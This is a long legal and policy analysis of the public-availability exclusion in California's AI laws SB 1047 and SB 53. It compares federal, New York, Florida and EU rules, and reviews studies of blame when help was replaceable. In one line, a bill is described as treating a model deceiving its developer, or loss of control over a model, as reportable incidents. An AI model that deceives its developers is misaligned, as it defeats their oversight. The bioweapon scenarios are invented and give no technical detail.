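The exclusion grew out of SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced in 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early draft that counted a harm only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. That test measured counterfactual uplift but didn't specify a baseline.

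Later versions instead excluded harms from publicly accessible information. This changed the question from how hard the attack would have been without the model to whether the information was publicly accessible elsewhere.

The new wording had a weakness, since a paper can be public and still be useless to most people. In August 2024 Wiener narrowed the clause to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person", in the final text reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, explained that information available only to people with highly specialized skills would no longer qualify. His example of a harm the bill would still cover was the "expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to make and release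 a biological weapon.

The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the clause as limiting the bill to marginal risks and excluding "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". Some readers took it to exempt anything already public, but a commenter on *my takes on sb 1047* objected that a developer could still be liable for public information beyond an ordinary person's reach. The amendment's wording fell short of Calvin's explanation, however, because an ordinary person can open a free virology paper even if he understands none of it.

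Newsom vetoed SB 1047, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that legislators focus on marginal risk, that is, whether models add to the risks society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the report, had also co-written the 2024 paper with Kapoor that made the marginal-risk argument about open models.

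Wiener's second bill, SB 53, had no public-availability exclusion until it was amended on 5 September 2025, less than a month before Newsom signed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the exclusion among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

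The committee does not identify who asked for the exclusion. The bill's critics included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, but the long industry letter the committee quotes is about other matters, such as trade secrets and penalties. Anthropic's letter of support doesn't mention the clause either. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public, which may be why no one has publicly claimed credit for the exclusion. The experts' advice on marginal risk would have given Wiener a respectable reason to agree to it.

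The two clauses look alike but differ in several ways:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| What must be public | The information | The information, in a substantially similar form |
| Who must be able to get it | An ordinary person, reasonably | Not specified |
| Which AI models count as a public source | Any model too small or cheap for the bill to cover | No general-purpose model |
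| What the clause leaves out | Harms | Foreseeable and material risks |

SB 53 is stricter about the form of the public version and about AI sources, but looser about who must be able to access the information, because it drops the reference to an ordinary person.

### How one definition controls the duties

SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of those duties refer to catastrophic risk, so they mostly don't cover anything outside the law's definition of that term.

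For a biological weapon, the definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must make that contribution by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon. The exclusion matters only if a risk meets all these conditions.

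A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The exclusion lets the developer omit risks from both documents if they come from information that is already publicly available, but it must still publish the documents.

The duty to report is more vulnerable to the exclusion. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Of the four kinds of incident the law defines, only harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized is likely to apply when an ordinary customer uses a chatbot to prepare an attack. If the information the model provided was already public in a substantially similar form, the risk doesn't legally count as catastrophic, regardless of how many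 people died, and the developer has nothing to report.

| Duty | Could the exclusion matter after a biological attack? |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework | The duty remains, but the framework can leave out public information |
| Summarize risk assessments at release | The duty remains, but the summary can leave out public information |
| Report harm from a customer's misuse | Yes, it could remove the duty |
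| Report deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model files | No, this duty does not depend on catastrophic risk |

A developer may not need the exclusion. An attack that killed six people would probably fall below the threshold of 50, and a plot that the police stopped would have caused no harm. The 24-hour reporting rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the September amendments limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. A company that found evidence of a half-made weapon in a customer's conversations could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to tell anyone, even though the committee's analysis gives the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of what a company must report to law enforcement at once.

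The exclusion also has no direct effect on lawsuits by victims. SB 53 did not make developers liable for harm caused by their models, a point MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* made about an earlier version of the bill. A developer that did not have to report an incident could still face a negligence claim like those in Florida, although its lawyers would probably cite the exclusion as evidence that California's legislature shared their view of public information.

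A company's own framework may set a stricter standard than the law's definition. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian law compares its models with the tools of 2021 and does not exempt help that draws on published science. If OpenAI failed to apply a safeguard it had promised, the state could argue that it had broken the law even if every fact in the chat log was public. OpenAI could answer that the law defines a framework as covering only catastrophic risks, so any broader promise was voluntary.

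### One invented attack

Suppose a man with no laboratory training spends months talking to a frontier model, then releases a known pathogen, and 60 people die or fall seriously ill. All the facts he needed were in ten free online scientific papers. The model combined them into one plan that suited his equipment and budget. It then corrected five mistakes he made while following the plan, three of which are covered in published troubleshooting guides.

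On the question of form, the developer would match each sentence of the plan to a paper. The state would compare the whole plan with the ten papers and point out that no public source contained anything like it. The state has the better argument. If availability alone were enough, the legislature could have stopped at "publicly accessible" without mentioning form, and courts try not to read a law in a way that makes some of its words pointless.

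The committee's analysis also supports the state. It contrasts a search engine, which might direct a person to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can "synthesize that information and guide a user". California courts may consult such analyses when a law's wording is unclear. But the committee was describing a previously unknown pathogen, and this man used a known one.

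The answer is less clear if, for example, a review article already combines nine of the ten papers. In that case, the model added one paper and fitted the plan to the man's budget. The law sets no percentage for "substantially similar", so a judge could reasonably rule either way.

The man could download all ten papers but could not follow them. The state would use Calvin's explanation of SB 1047 to argue that the information was accessible only to specialists. That argument is harder to make under SB 53, which doesn't mention an ordinary person. The developer would say that the legislature knew how to include an ordinary-person test and left it out. This point is fair but not decisive, because SB 1047 was a different bill that never became law, and nobody has explained the omission.

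The state could argue that the word "form" makes the reader's abilities relevant. A page of specialist language and a page of simple instructions may contain the same facts, but they are hardly in the same form to someone who can use only one of them.

A paper can also be public but harder to get than these ten. It may cost $40 to read, or be held at only one university. SB 53 sets no limit on the cost or effort of getting a copy, and a developer could probably find a printed source for almost anything with a good librarian's help.

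SB 53 excludes "information", while the main definition refers to "assistance". The state could argue that a chatbot gives assistance when it tells someone what to change after a failed attempt, as a tutor would, and that the exclusion doesn't cover this. The developer would reply that a chatbot produces only text, so all of its help is information. Even if the developer is right, it would still have to show that the corrections were publicly available, and it can't do that for two of the five mistakes.

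Nor does the exclusion simply apply or not apply to the whole conversation. It removes the risk from the public information, and the state can still ask whether the rest of the help contributed materially. The result may then depend on how a court classifies each part. Suppose experts agreed on these invented figures:

| Help available to the man | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The ten papers and the published guides alone | 2% |
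| The model repeats and explains passages from them | 3% |
| The model also combines them into a tailored plan | 5% |
| The model also makes the two unpublished corrections | 8% |

If the exclusion removes only the repeated passages, the remaining help raised his chance of success from 3% to 8%, and the probability of causation is 63%. If it removes the tailored plan as well, the remaining help raised his chance from 5% to 8%, and the probability falls to 38%. The model did the same things in both calculations. A court might find a material contribution even at 38%, because the law doesn't require that the attack would more likely than not have failed without the model.

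On these facts the state should win, because a plan good enough to count as expert-level assistance for this man is unlikely to exist in a similar form anywhere else. The developer would have a much stronger defense if the model had only copied out one published expert protocol.

### Who decides, and how soon

SB 53 has no rule about who must prove that information was public. In a lawsuit, the attorney general, who enforces the law, would have to prove that the developer broke it. But California courts usually expect a party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies, so the developer would have to prove that the information was public. The developer could reply that the exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so the attorney general must prove that it doesn't apply. Who has the burden of proof could decide the case if the chat log is incomplete or experts disagree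 about how similar two documents are.

Long before any trial, the developer decides whether the exclusion applies. It holds the conversations, and for the first few days it may be the only party that knows its model was involved. It has fifteen days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, which is not enough time to run the search-only comparison that would show what a person like the attacker could have found. A company might even argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident because it doesn't know whether the information was public.

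A cautious company would file anyway, since the law allows it to amend the report later and exempts the report from public-records requests. But the state's reporting form must include the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a company that fills it in is close to admitting that its model gave expert-level help that was not publicly available. The state may pass the report to the legislature or the federal government, and victims' lawyers would try to obtain it.

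The penalty for wrongly staying silent is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large". A developer would probably worry more about its reputation. If it kept quiet for a month after 60 people were hurt, then said the information was in a library, it would face an even harsher legislative hearing than if it had reported promptly.

Two other parts of the law make it riskier for a company not to report an incident. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, although officials need not review their reports. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a violation of its disclosure rules if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened, even if they turn out to be wrong that their company misused the exclusion.

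SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that this rule would encourage companies to say nothing about such risks. After an attack, the rule could also apply to a company spokesman's claim that everything in the chat log was already online. If the claim was false and he had not checked, the attorney general could sue over the statement itself. If it was true, the public-availability exclusion might mean that the statement was not about a catastrophic risk.

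### Other models as public sources

A developer cannot use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answers, so new models do not expand what counts as publicly available, at least under this clause. SB 1047 was weaker here because the only models its exclusion ruled out as public sources were those the bill covered, which were very large and cost more than $100 million to train. If a smaller chatbot could explain virology papers to anyone who asked, that explanation was arguably accessible to an ordinary person, and the largest developers could have cited it to claim the exclusion.

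Rival models could still matter under another part of the definition. A developer might concede that the help its model gave was not publicly available but deny that releasing the model "materially" added to the danger, because the attacker could have downloaded a similar model for free.

SB 53 also doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer becomes public information once a user pastes it onto a forum. A developer whose model later gave the same advice would call the forum a public source, and the state would say the advice still came from a foundation model. It may often be impossible to tell who wrote an anonymous post.

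### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, used a causation test instead. Future of Privacy Forum explains that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it. A developer could have used public availability as evidence under that test, by arguing that a model that only repeats a textbook is not a substantial factor in the harm. But it would have had to argue about the whole attack rather than the source of each fact. The bill would also have given developers 72 hours to report an incident and fined them up to $10 million for a first violation.

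New York has since amended the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Any state that adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk also adopts the exclusion, unless its legislators remove it. A comparison of SB 53 with New York's final text or Illinois's SB 315 should therefore start with the definitions before the list of duties, because two laws with the same 15-day deadline could treat the same attack differently.

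The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is closer to a test of uplift. Its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. A model can lower those barriers using only published papers, so the hypothetical attack above would fit the description. The wording still needs a baseline, and a developer could argue that search engines and older chatbots had already lowered the barriers.

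### Is the exclusion worth having?

The best reason for an exclusion is that a law about catastrophic risk should not make developers treat ordinary biology questions as a compliance problem. Medical students ask chatbots how diseases spread, and historians ask about the anthrax letters. If a developer had to assess and report on the dangers of information found in any library, it might make its models refuse such questions, and the public would lose useful answers without becoming any safer. There is also a free-speech concern, like the one that led the Justice Department to advise Congress in 1997 against banning bomb manuals outright.

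These are good reasons for exempting information found in libraries, but SB 53 hardly needed a separate clause for that. A model that repeats an encyclopedia article is not giving expert-level assistance or contributing materially to mass death. The free-speech argument is also weaker for SB 53 than for a ban, since the law forbids no answers and mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. The exclusion does add some certainty, because developers can know in advance that a model's reproducing a published protocol does not count as a catastrophic risk.

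In harder cases, the exclusion adds uncertainty. Investigators may need months to work out what a model contributed to an attack. Under SB 53, the duty to report depends on part of that question, so a company has to answer it alone, within days, before the state has seen the evidence. If the company decides not to file a report, officials don't get the information they would need to check its answer.

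The legislature could have kept the exclusion for frameworks and risk assessments, where developers have time to think, and dropped it from the definition of an incident. A company would then report any mass-casualty attack in which its model gave substantial help, and could attach a list of public sources that contained the same information. SB 53's annual review won't make this change. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

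## Whether people accept that someone else would have supplied the help

California put a version of the already-online defense into a statute, but voters and legislators judging a developer after an attack would be deciding whether to accept a familiar excuse, not applying a statute. The excuse is that if the developer's chatbot had not helped the attacker, something else would have. Economists have studied whether such an excuse makes people behave worse, and psychologists have studied how much responsibility onlookers assign to someone who was easy to replace.

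### What people do when someone else would do it anyway

Economists call "if I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir used a series of experiments to test whether people justify selfish actions this way. In a 2017 version of the paper, they reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to be selfish if someone else would otherwise have acted selfishly. In the published version, they conclude more cautiously that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

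There is a clear norm against helping someone make a biological weapon, but not against answering a student's question about a virus. A developer should therefore find the excuse easier to use if the user posed as a student than if the user announced a plan.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money to agree to the killing of mice. Some participants each decided alone whether one mouse would die. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one member agreed. Significantly more people agreed in the groups.

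A group member's choice mattered only if the other seven all refused. If half of all people would agree, the chance of all seven refusing is 1 in 128, so agreeing causes an average of one sixteenth of a mouse death. Someone who agrees when deciding alone causes one death for the same money. In an earlier paper on the same question, Falk and Szech found that people's beliefs about whether their choice would be decisive were a main cause of the results, and that the effect grew when people repeated the experiment.

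Evidence from markets is more disputed. In a 2013 experiment, also by Falk and Szech, about 46% of people deciding alone would let a mouse die for €10, compared with about 76% in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later found that the gap disappeared when people in both settings decided repeatedly. But according to a University of Bologna seminar summary, Giorgia Romagnoli and her co-authors found that morals eroded fully in markets where people could trade several units, mainly because of the replacement excuse. Their participants also came to underestimate how moral others were.

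These experiments all measure what people do when they have the excuse, not how onlookers judge them, so they are better evidence about developers than about voters. A company deciding whether to release a model that rivals already match is in much the same position as a member of the group of eight, and it may overestimate how willing its rivals are to release theirs.

### How onlookers judge someone who made no difference

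Three police marksmen shot a barrister during a siege at his London home, and each inflicted a wound that would have killed him. He would still have died if any one of them had held his fire. If a shot counts as a cause only when it made a difference to whether he died, then none of the marksmen caused his death, which is absurd.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, use this case to introduce a rule that the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004:

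responsibility = 1 / (1 + N)

A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action decided the outcome. If three marksmen fire and any one shot would have been enough, two would have had to hold their fire for the third's shot to be decisive, so N is 2 and each marksman's responsibility is a third. Someone whose action was already decisive has a responsibility of 1. Under this rule, a developer whose help one other source would certainly have replaced has a responsibility of a half, whereas the probability of causation would be zero.

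Lagnado and colleagues tested how well the rule matches people's judgments. They recruited 40 people online to judge teams in a game show, where each player had to click on a moving dot a set number of times. The judges rated from 0 to 100 how responsible Player A was for the team's result. In one set of four situations, the team's task stayed the same and only the players' results varied:

| Other results that would have to change before A's mattered (N) | The rule, out of 100 | Average rating |
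|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 48 |
| 1 | 50 | 58 |
| 0 | 100 | 82 |
| 0 | 100 | 90 |

The judges rated A considerably lower when A made no difference, but still gave A about half of the maximum. They also disagreed about players who made no difference, with a standard deviation of over 30 points. Presumably some judges would accept "it would have happened anyway" as nearly a full excuse and others would hardly count it.

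The ratings also depended on how important A's role had looked before the game began. In two situations with the same N, A's average rating was 25 when the role looked less important and 66 when it looked more important. When all four players failed, people held A more responsible if every player had needed to succeed than if one success would have been enough. This is surprising, because A alone could have changed the result only in the game that needed one success.

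An attacker needs only one source of dangerous help, so keeping it from him requires every source to withhold it, as in the game in which every player must succeed. If the public sees it that way, a developer will gain little by pointing out that a website failed too. But the players were teammates with assigned tasks, and nobody has asked most websites to screen their readers, although a developer that has published a list of safeguards has accepted such a task.

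People can blame someone more for a larger mistake even when a smaller one would have led to the same outcome. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, had people play in teams of four, estimating how many triangles a complicated figure contained. In one version, the team lost if any player's estimate was off by more than two. According to Lagnado and colleagues, a player who was off by four got more blame for a loss than one who was off by three, although either error was enough to lose the game. A chat log full of shocking answers might similarly increase the blame on a developer even if the attacker could have found every answer elsewhere.

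In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested more directly how people judge contributors who could have been replaced, using three experiments with 100 people each. Half the participants judged villagers who had built a ship together, and the other half judged gears in a machine. Each ship needed one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor, and participants knew that all three had contributed equally. The experiments varied how many other villagers could have done each job, and the later ones also varied how busy those villagers were.

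If the possible replacements would have been available with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the chance that at least one could have stepped in is

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…

If three carpenters could each serve as a replacement and each is 75% likely to be free, the chance that at least one is free is 98%, compared with 58% if each is 25% likely to be free.

People held easily replaced villagers less responsible, but not by much. A villager with four readily available replacements had an average responsibility rating of 63.3 out of 100, compared with 69.5 for one whose four replacements were busy. In Wu and Gerstenberg's statistical model of the first experiment, a villager's rating falls from about 88 with no possible replacement to about 60 with a certain one. In the second experiment, the fall was from about 77 to 64.

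The first replacement made the biggest difference, and each additional one mattered less. If judgments of developers follow the same pattern, a company that finds one usable public source gains most of the benefit of this defense, and listing 30 more will hardly help. A virology paper that a novice cannot follow would not be a usable source for him.

In each of the first two experiments, about a third of the people who judged villagers were best described as ignoring replacements. One participant explained that a ship needed all three trades, so the three villagers shared the credit equally no matter how many others were available.

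Every ship in these experiments succeeded, which is an important limitation for judging the defense. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame for bad outcomes in the same way, but they did not test this. Their participants were also young, with an average age of 25 in the online experiments and 20 in the one with Stanford students. The three papers are not fully independent confirmation of one another, because Tobias Gerstenberg co-wrote all of them.

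The attacker's own guilt could do more for a developer's defense than the claim that someone else would have supplied the help. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), observers judged two companies after an oil spill and held the one that made the decision more responsible than the one that installed the rig. After a biological attack, most people would surely blame the attacker first. But responsibility does not have to add up to 100%, and courts do not shorten a murderer's sentence simply because he had an accomplice. People could still blame the developer as well.

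### Deaths and blame

People often judge the same conduct more harshly when it turns out worse, a problem philosophers call moral luck. Suppose a chatbot gives the same answers to two men. One accidentally destroys the culture he is growing, and the other kills 200 people. The developer would almost certainly face far more anger over the killings, even though the answers were equally available online to both men.

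It is less clear why the outcome matters. A death may increase blame directly, or it may convince people that whoever contributed to it must have been careless. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) reports two experiments that investigated both possibilities. The first, with 300 people, repeated two earlier studies about a man who accidentally kills a suspected intruder. The researchers varied his carelessness by arming him with either a bat or a gun, and his luck by making the dead person either a burglar or someone else.

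If deaths increase blame by making a developer look careless, the developer can respond with evidence of its precautions. That evidence will help less if people are reacting to the deaths themselves. Hindsight can also make an event seem to have been likely all along, so a jury that knows about 200 deaths may find it hard to believe that the developer could not have foreseen them.

### What the polls asked

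Opinion polls show considerable worry about AI but provide little evidence on whether people accept the already-online defense. For *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the Bullfinch Group polled 2,000 American adults from 6 to 11 September 2025 on behalf of Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. The survey asked whether people thought AI could be put to dangerous uses within a few years, and gave two examples, developing "biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons" and blackmailing users. Among all adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

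The question combines weapons with blackmail, so someone worried only about blackmail would also say yes. It does not cover who should be held responsible or mention that the information might already be public, so someone who thought developers were blameless could also say yes. Another question was whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", which concerns rules for release rather than blame after a crime.

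Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults that the polling firm sponsored itself and ran from 6 to 16 March 2026. Respondents ranked four options from "1-most responsible to 4-least responsible" for AI content. Only 12.4% ranked "the platform where the content was posted" first, but another 32.5% ranked it second, so the title understates how much responsibility people assigned to platforms. The platform here is the site that carries the content, which may have no connection to the company that built the model.

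The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* is closer to the subject but older, probably from 2023. The institute, an advocacy group, reported that 73% of voters thought AI companies should be liable for harms from technology they create. "Harms" could refer to those caused by a faulty product or by a customer's crime, and the summary does not cover public information. Some of the 73% might change their minds if they heard that a criminal had used a chatbot to find information already available in a library book.

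Participants in these polls and experiments did not judge a developer after a biological attack in which the model's information was already public. A reasonable guess from the experiments is that the defense would lead many people to blame the developer somewhat less, while a sizeable minority would blame it just as much. That might matter to a jury deciding a close case. It would probably not protect a company at a hearing after hundreds of deaths, where a senator only has to think the developer deserves some of the blame.

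### An experiment that would test the defense

Researchers could test this guess with a survey experiment. All participants would read about the same invented attack, with the same death toll and the same description of what the chatbot did. The researchers would randomly choose who also learned that all the information was in published sources and, separately, who learned that the developer had warned before release that its model might help a novice make a biological weapon.

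The experiment should include the warning because a developer's earlier statements could cancel the benefit of its defense. Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted in NDTV's *Can ChatGPT Be Charged In A Murder?* (2026), said that a criminal case against an AI company would be more compelling if internal documents showed that the company had recognised the risks. A public warning might hurt the company in the same way, or people might give it credit for honesty.

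Each person would rate the developer's blame from 0 to 100. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| | No warning mentioned | Earlier warning mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing said about public sources | 70 | 80 |
| Information was in public sources | 60 | 78 |

On these figures, the defense reduces blame by ten points for a company that gave no warning, but by only two for one that did. It would therefore do little to help a company with a system card like OpenAI's.

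If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point effect of the public-source fact. It would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a six-point difference in that effect between people who read about a warning and people who did not.

Researchers should also ask respondents whether they would support a new law and whether the company should pay the victims. Someone could rate the company's blame at only 30 and still want the law.

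An experiment should test the claim "the information was public" separately from "he would have succeeded without the chatbot", because otherwise researchers could not tell which one people had accepted. The same fact could also have a different effect coming from a company spokesman than in a neutral report, because people may dislike hearing a company make excuses. To test this, some respondents could get the fact from the company and others from an investigator.

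Real voters would also hear the critics' answer. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) has a questionnaire on AI that is a useful model because it gives people background information and arguments for and against each policy before asking their opinion. This experiment could similarly tell some respondents that the attacker had failed to follow the published papers until the chatbot explained them.

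The experiment would work best before any attack. Afterward, many respondents would already have heard the company's statement on the news, so researchers could no longer choose at random who heard it.

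## Which rules depend on proving uplift, and which do not

A voter who thinks the developer deserves little blame may still want a new law after an attempted biological attack. The already-online defense would hinder some laws more than others. A court usually has to find that the chatbot made a difference before awarding damages, but a law requiring companies to test their models applies regardless of how much the chatbot helped a particular attacker.

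### Suing and prosecuting developers

Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence normally has to prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused him real harm. The developer would use the already-online defense mainly to contest causation.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a federal duty of care that would not depend on proving uplift. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products, before any attack occurred. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean, and a developer would probably argue that it is unreasonable to spend heavily on withholding information that is already public. Public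 availability would then affect how careful the company had to be.

Other federal proposals would create new rights to sue over hacking by AI agents. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan. Victims of a biological attack would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law, as the families in Florida are doing.

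James Uthmeier's September proposal for Florida includes payments to victims as well as criminal penalties. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that it would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that "participates in a crime". In FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, the test is whether the product helps "aid or abet" criminal activity. Neither phrase comes from a bill, because nobody had drafted one. Infobae's *Florida apunta contra empresas tecnológicas por delitos con inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the proposal had not yet settled how much a company would have to know, or how to tell a hypothetical question from real assistance.

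If Florida applies ordinary accomplice law, prosecutors may not have to show that the crime depended on the chatbot's help. In *State v. Tally* (1894), an Alabama judge had tried to stop a telegram from warning a man that killers were after him. The state's Supreme Court held that help can make someone an accomplice even if the victim would have died anyway, as long as it made the killing easier. But the judge had wanted the killers to succeed, and it would be very hard to prove that an AI company had a similar intent. Uthmeier seems aware of this problem, since he says in WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) that his office is looking at what executives intended and how much they knew.

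He has also answered the already-online defense. Infobae reports his view that some platforms no longer just offer public information, since they can answer one question after another, choose between options and give detailed instructions. A law based on that view would depend on the kind of help the chatbot gave, which a prosecutor could prove from the chat log without estimating anyone's chance of success.

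### Reporting incidents and reporting users

After the Wall Street Journal's investigation of ChatGPT in July 2026, the Greek site Newsit reported that bipartisan bills in Congress would require AI companies to report signs that users were seeking information about weapons of mass destruction. DonanımHaber's Turkish account of the same investigation names two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

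The first of these differs somewhat from Newsit's description. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report certain incidents and capabilities to the Commerce Department. They would have to report a capability that could materially help someone develop, acquire or use a biological weapon "by providing uplift to actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities". The bill has no separate duty to report a user who asks for a weapon. It also isn't bipartisan. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one sponsor, Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, and shows the bill in committee.

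Because the reporting duty refers to "uplift", a developer could use the already-online defense against it. The developer could say it had nothing to report, since its users could have got the same capability from published papers. That dispute would be about what the model could do for people in general, which a trial with volunteers can measure. Nobody would have to prove what the model did for one attacker. The developer must report once it "reasonably believes" that the trigger applies, and it can add missing facts later.

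Moran's bill also covers near misses. A developer would have to report if a serious incident was likely and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to its safeguards, such as the user's lack of ability. If a man with a chatbot's instructions botched his toxin, his mistake would not excuse the company from reporting. But the near miss must still resemble one of the other triggers, so the company could raise the question of uplift here too.

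Under the bill, neither a court nor a regulator could use a report against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. This is a good answer to the worry that filling in California's reporting form comes close to a confession. Victims could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. The penalty for a violation could reach $2 million for each day it continued.

The other main federal bill gives developers more room to use the defense. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte with Trahan, copies California's public-availability exclusion word for word, as a comparison with the state law on Counsel Stack confirms. Its main definition repeats the idea, so a model contributes to a catastrophic risk from a biological weapon only if it gives "assistance that is not publicly available".

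That repetition could matter a great deal because, under the copied exclusion, other foundation models do not count as public sources, while the main definition has no such limit. A developer could argue that help from a rival's free chatbot is publicly available, so its own model's identical help falls outside the law. The government would reply that this reading makes the exclusion's limit pointless, and would probably have the better argument, but clearer drafting would avoid the dispute.

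*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that the bill would require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and that three of the four types of reportable incident need not involve harm. Those three are interference with a model's files, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk. An ordinary customer's misuse would normally fall under this fourth type, as it would under California's law, so the company might not have to report a plot that the police stopped.

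A duty to report users would be simpler, because it would depend on what the user wrote, not on whether the answers were already in a library. American law generally lets companies decide whether to make such reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Uthmeier wants police to be alerted when someone keeps asking about weapons, places, times and ways to hide evidence.

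The difficulty with requiring companies to report suspicious users is false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning a biological attack. Software catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent users. The company would have nine real cases and about 10,000 false ones. It could not sensibly send them all to the police, so the law would need to require more than a suspicious question, such as a stated plan or a reviewer's judgment that the threat was credible.

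### Testing models before release

Legislators can require testing before any attack happens. The Senate draft would have scientists at the national laboratories test whether the most powerful models make biological or nuclear weapons easier to design, according to Okaz's *أمريكا تتحرك لمنع نماذج الـ«AI» من المساعدة في تطوير أسلحة نووية وبيولوجية*, which relays Reuters. An earlier bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would assign the testing to the Energy Department and fine a company at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part or for deploying a model illegally.

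Testing makes the argument about uplift easier to settle, but it doesn't end it. If a model can fail the test, officials need a pass mark, and a pass mark for uplift needs a baseline of what people can do without the model. Officials can choose that baseline before they know which company's model will fail. They can also test hundreds of volunteers instead of reconstructing the knowledge of one suspect, who may be dead or refuse to talk.

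The FRONTIER Act shows how a standard for adequate precautions can be flawed. It would require the largest developers to get an outside assessment of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information. If a model helped both a drug company and an attacker with the same published method, the assessor could count the benefit to the drug company but would have to ignore the danger from the attacker.

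Maggie Hassan's plans fit under testing and reporting, though she has not published a bill with a checkable trigger. In *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (Tom's Guide, 2026), she said her committee would "prioritize developing legislation" on AI's risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. GAO's test had no comparison group, so it is better evidence for requiring tests than for finding uplift.

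### Restricting answers, customers and downloads

Developers already restrict who gets detailed biological answers. OpenAI's controlled-access programmes give approved researchers fewer automated restrictions, according to IBTimes UK. The proposals in Congress would mostly let the government restrict a whole model.

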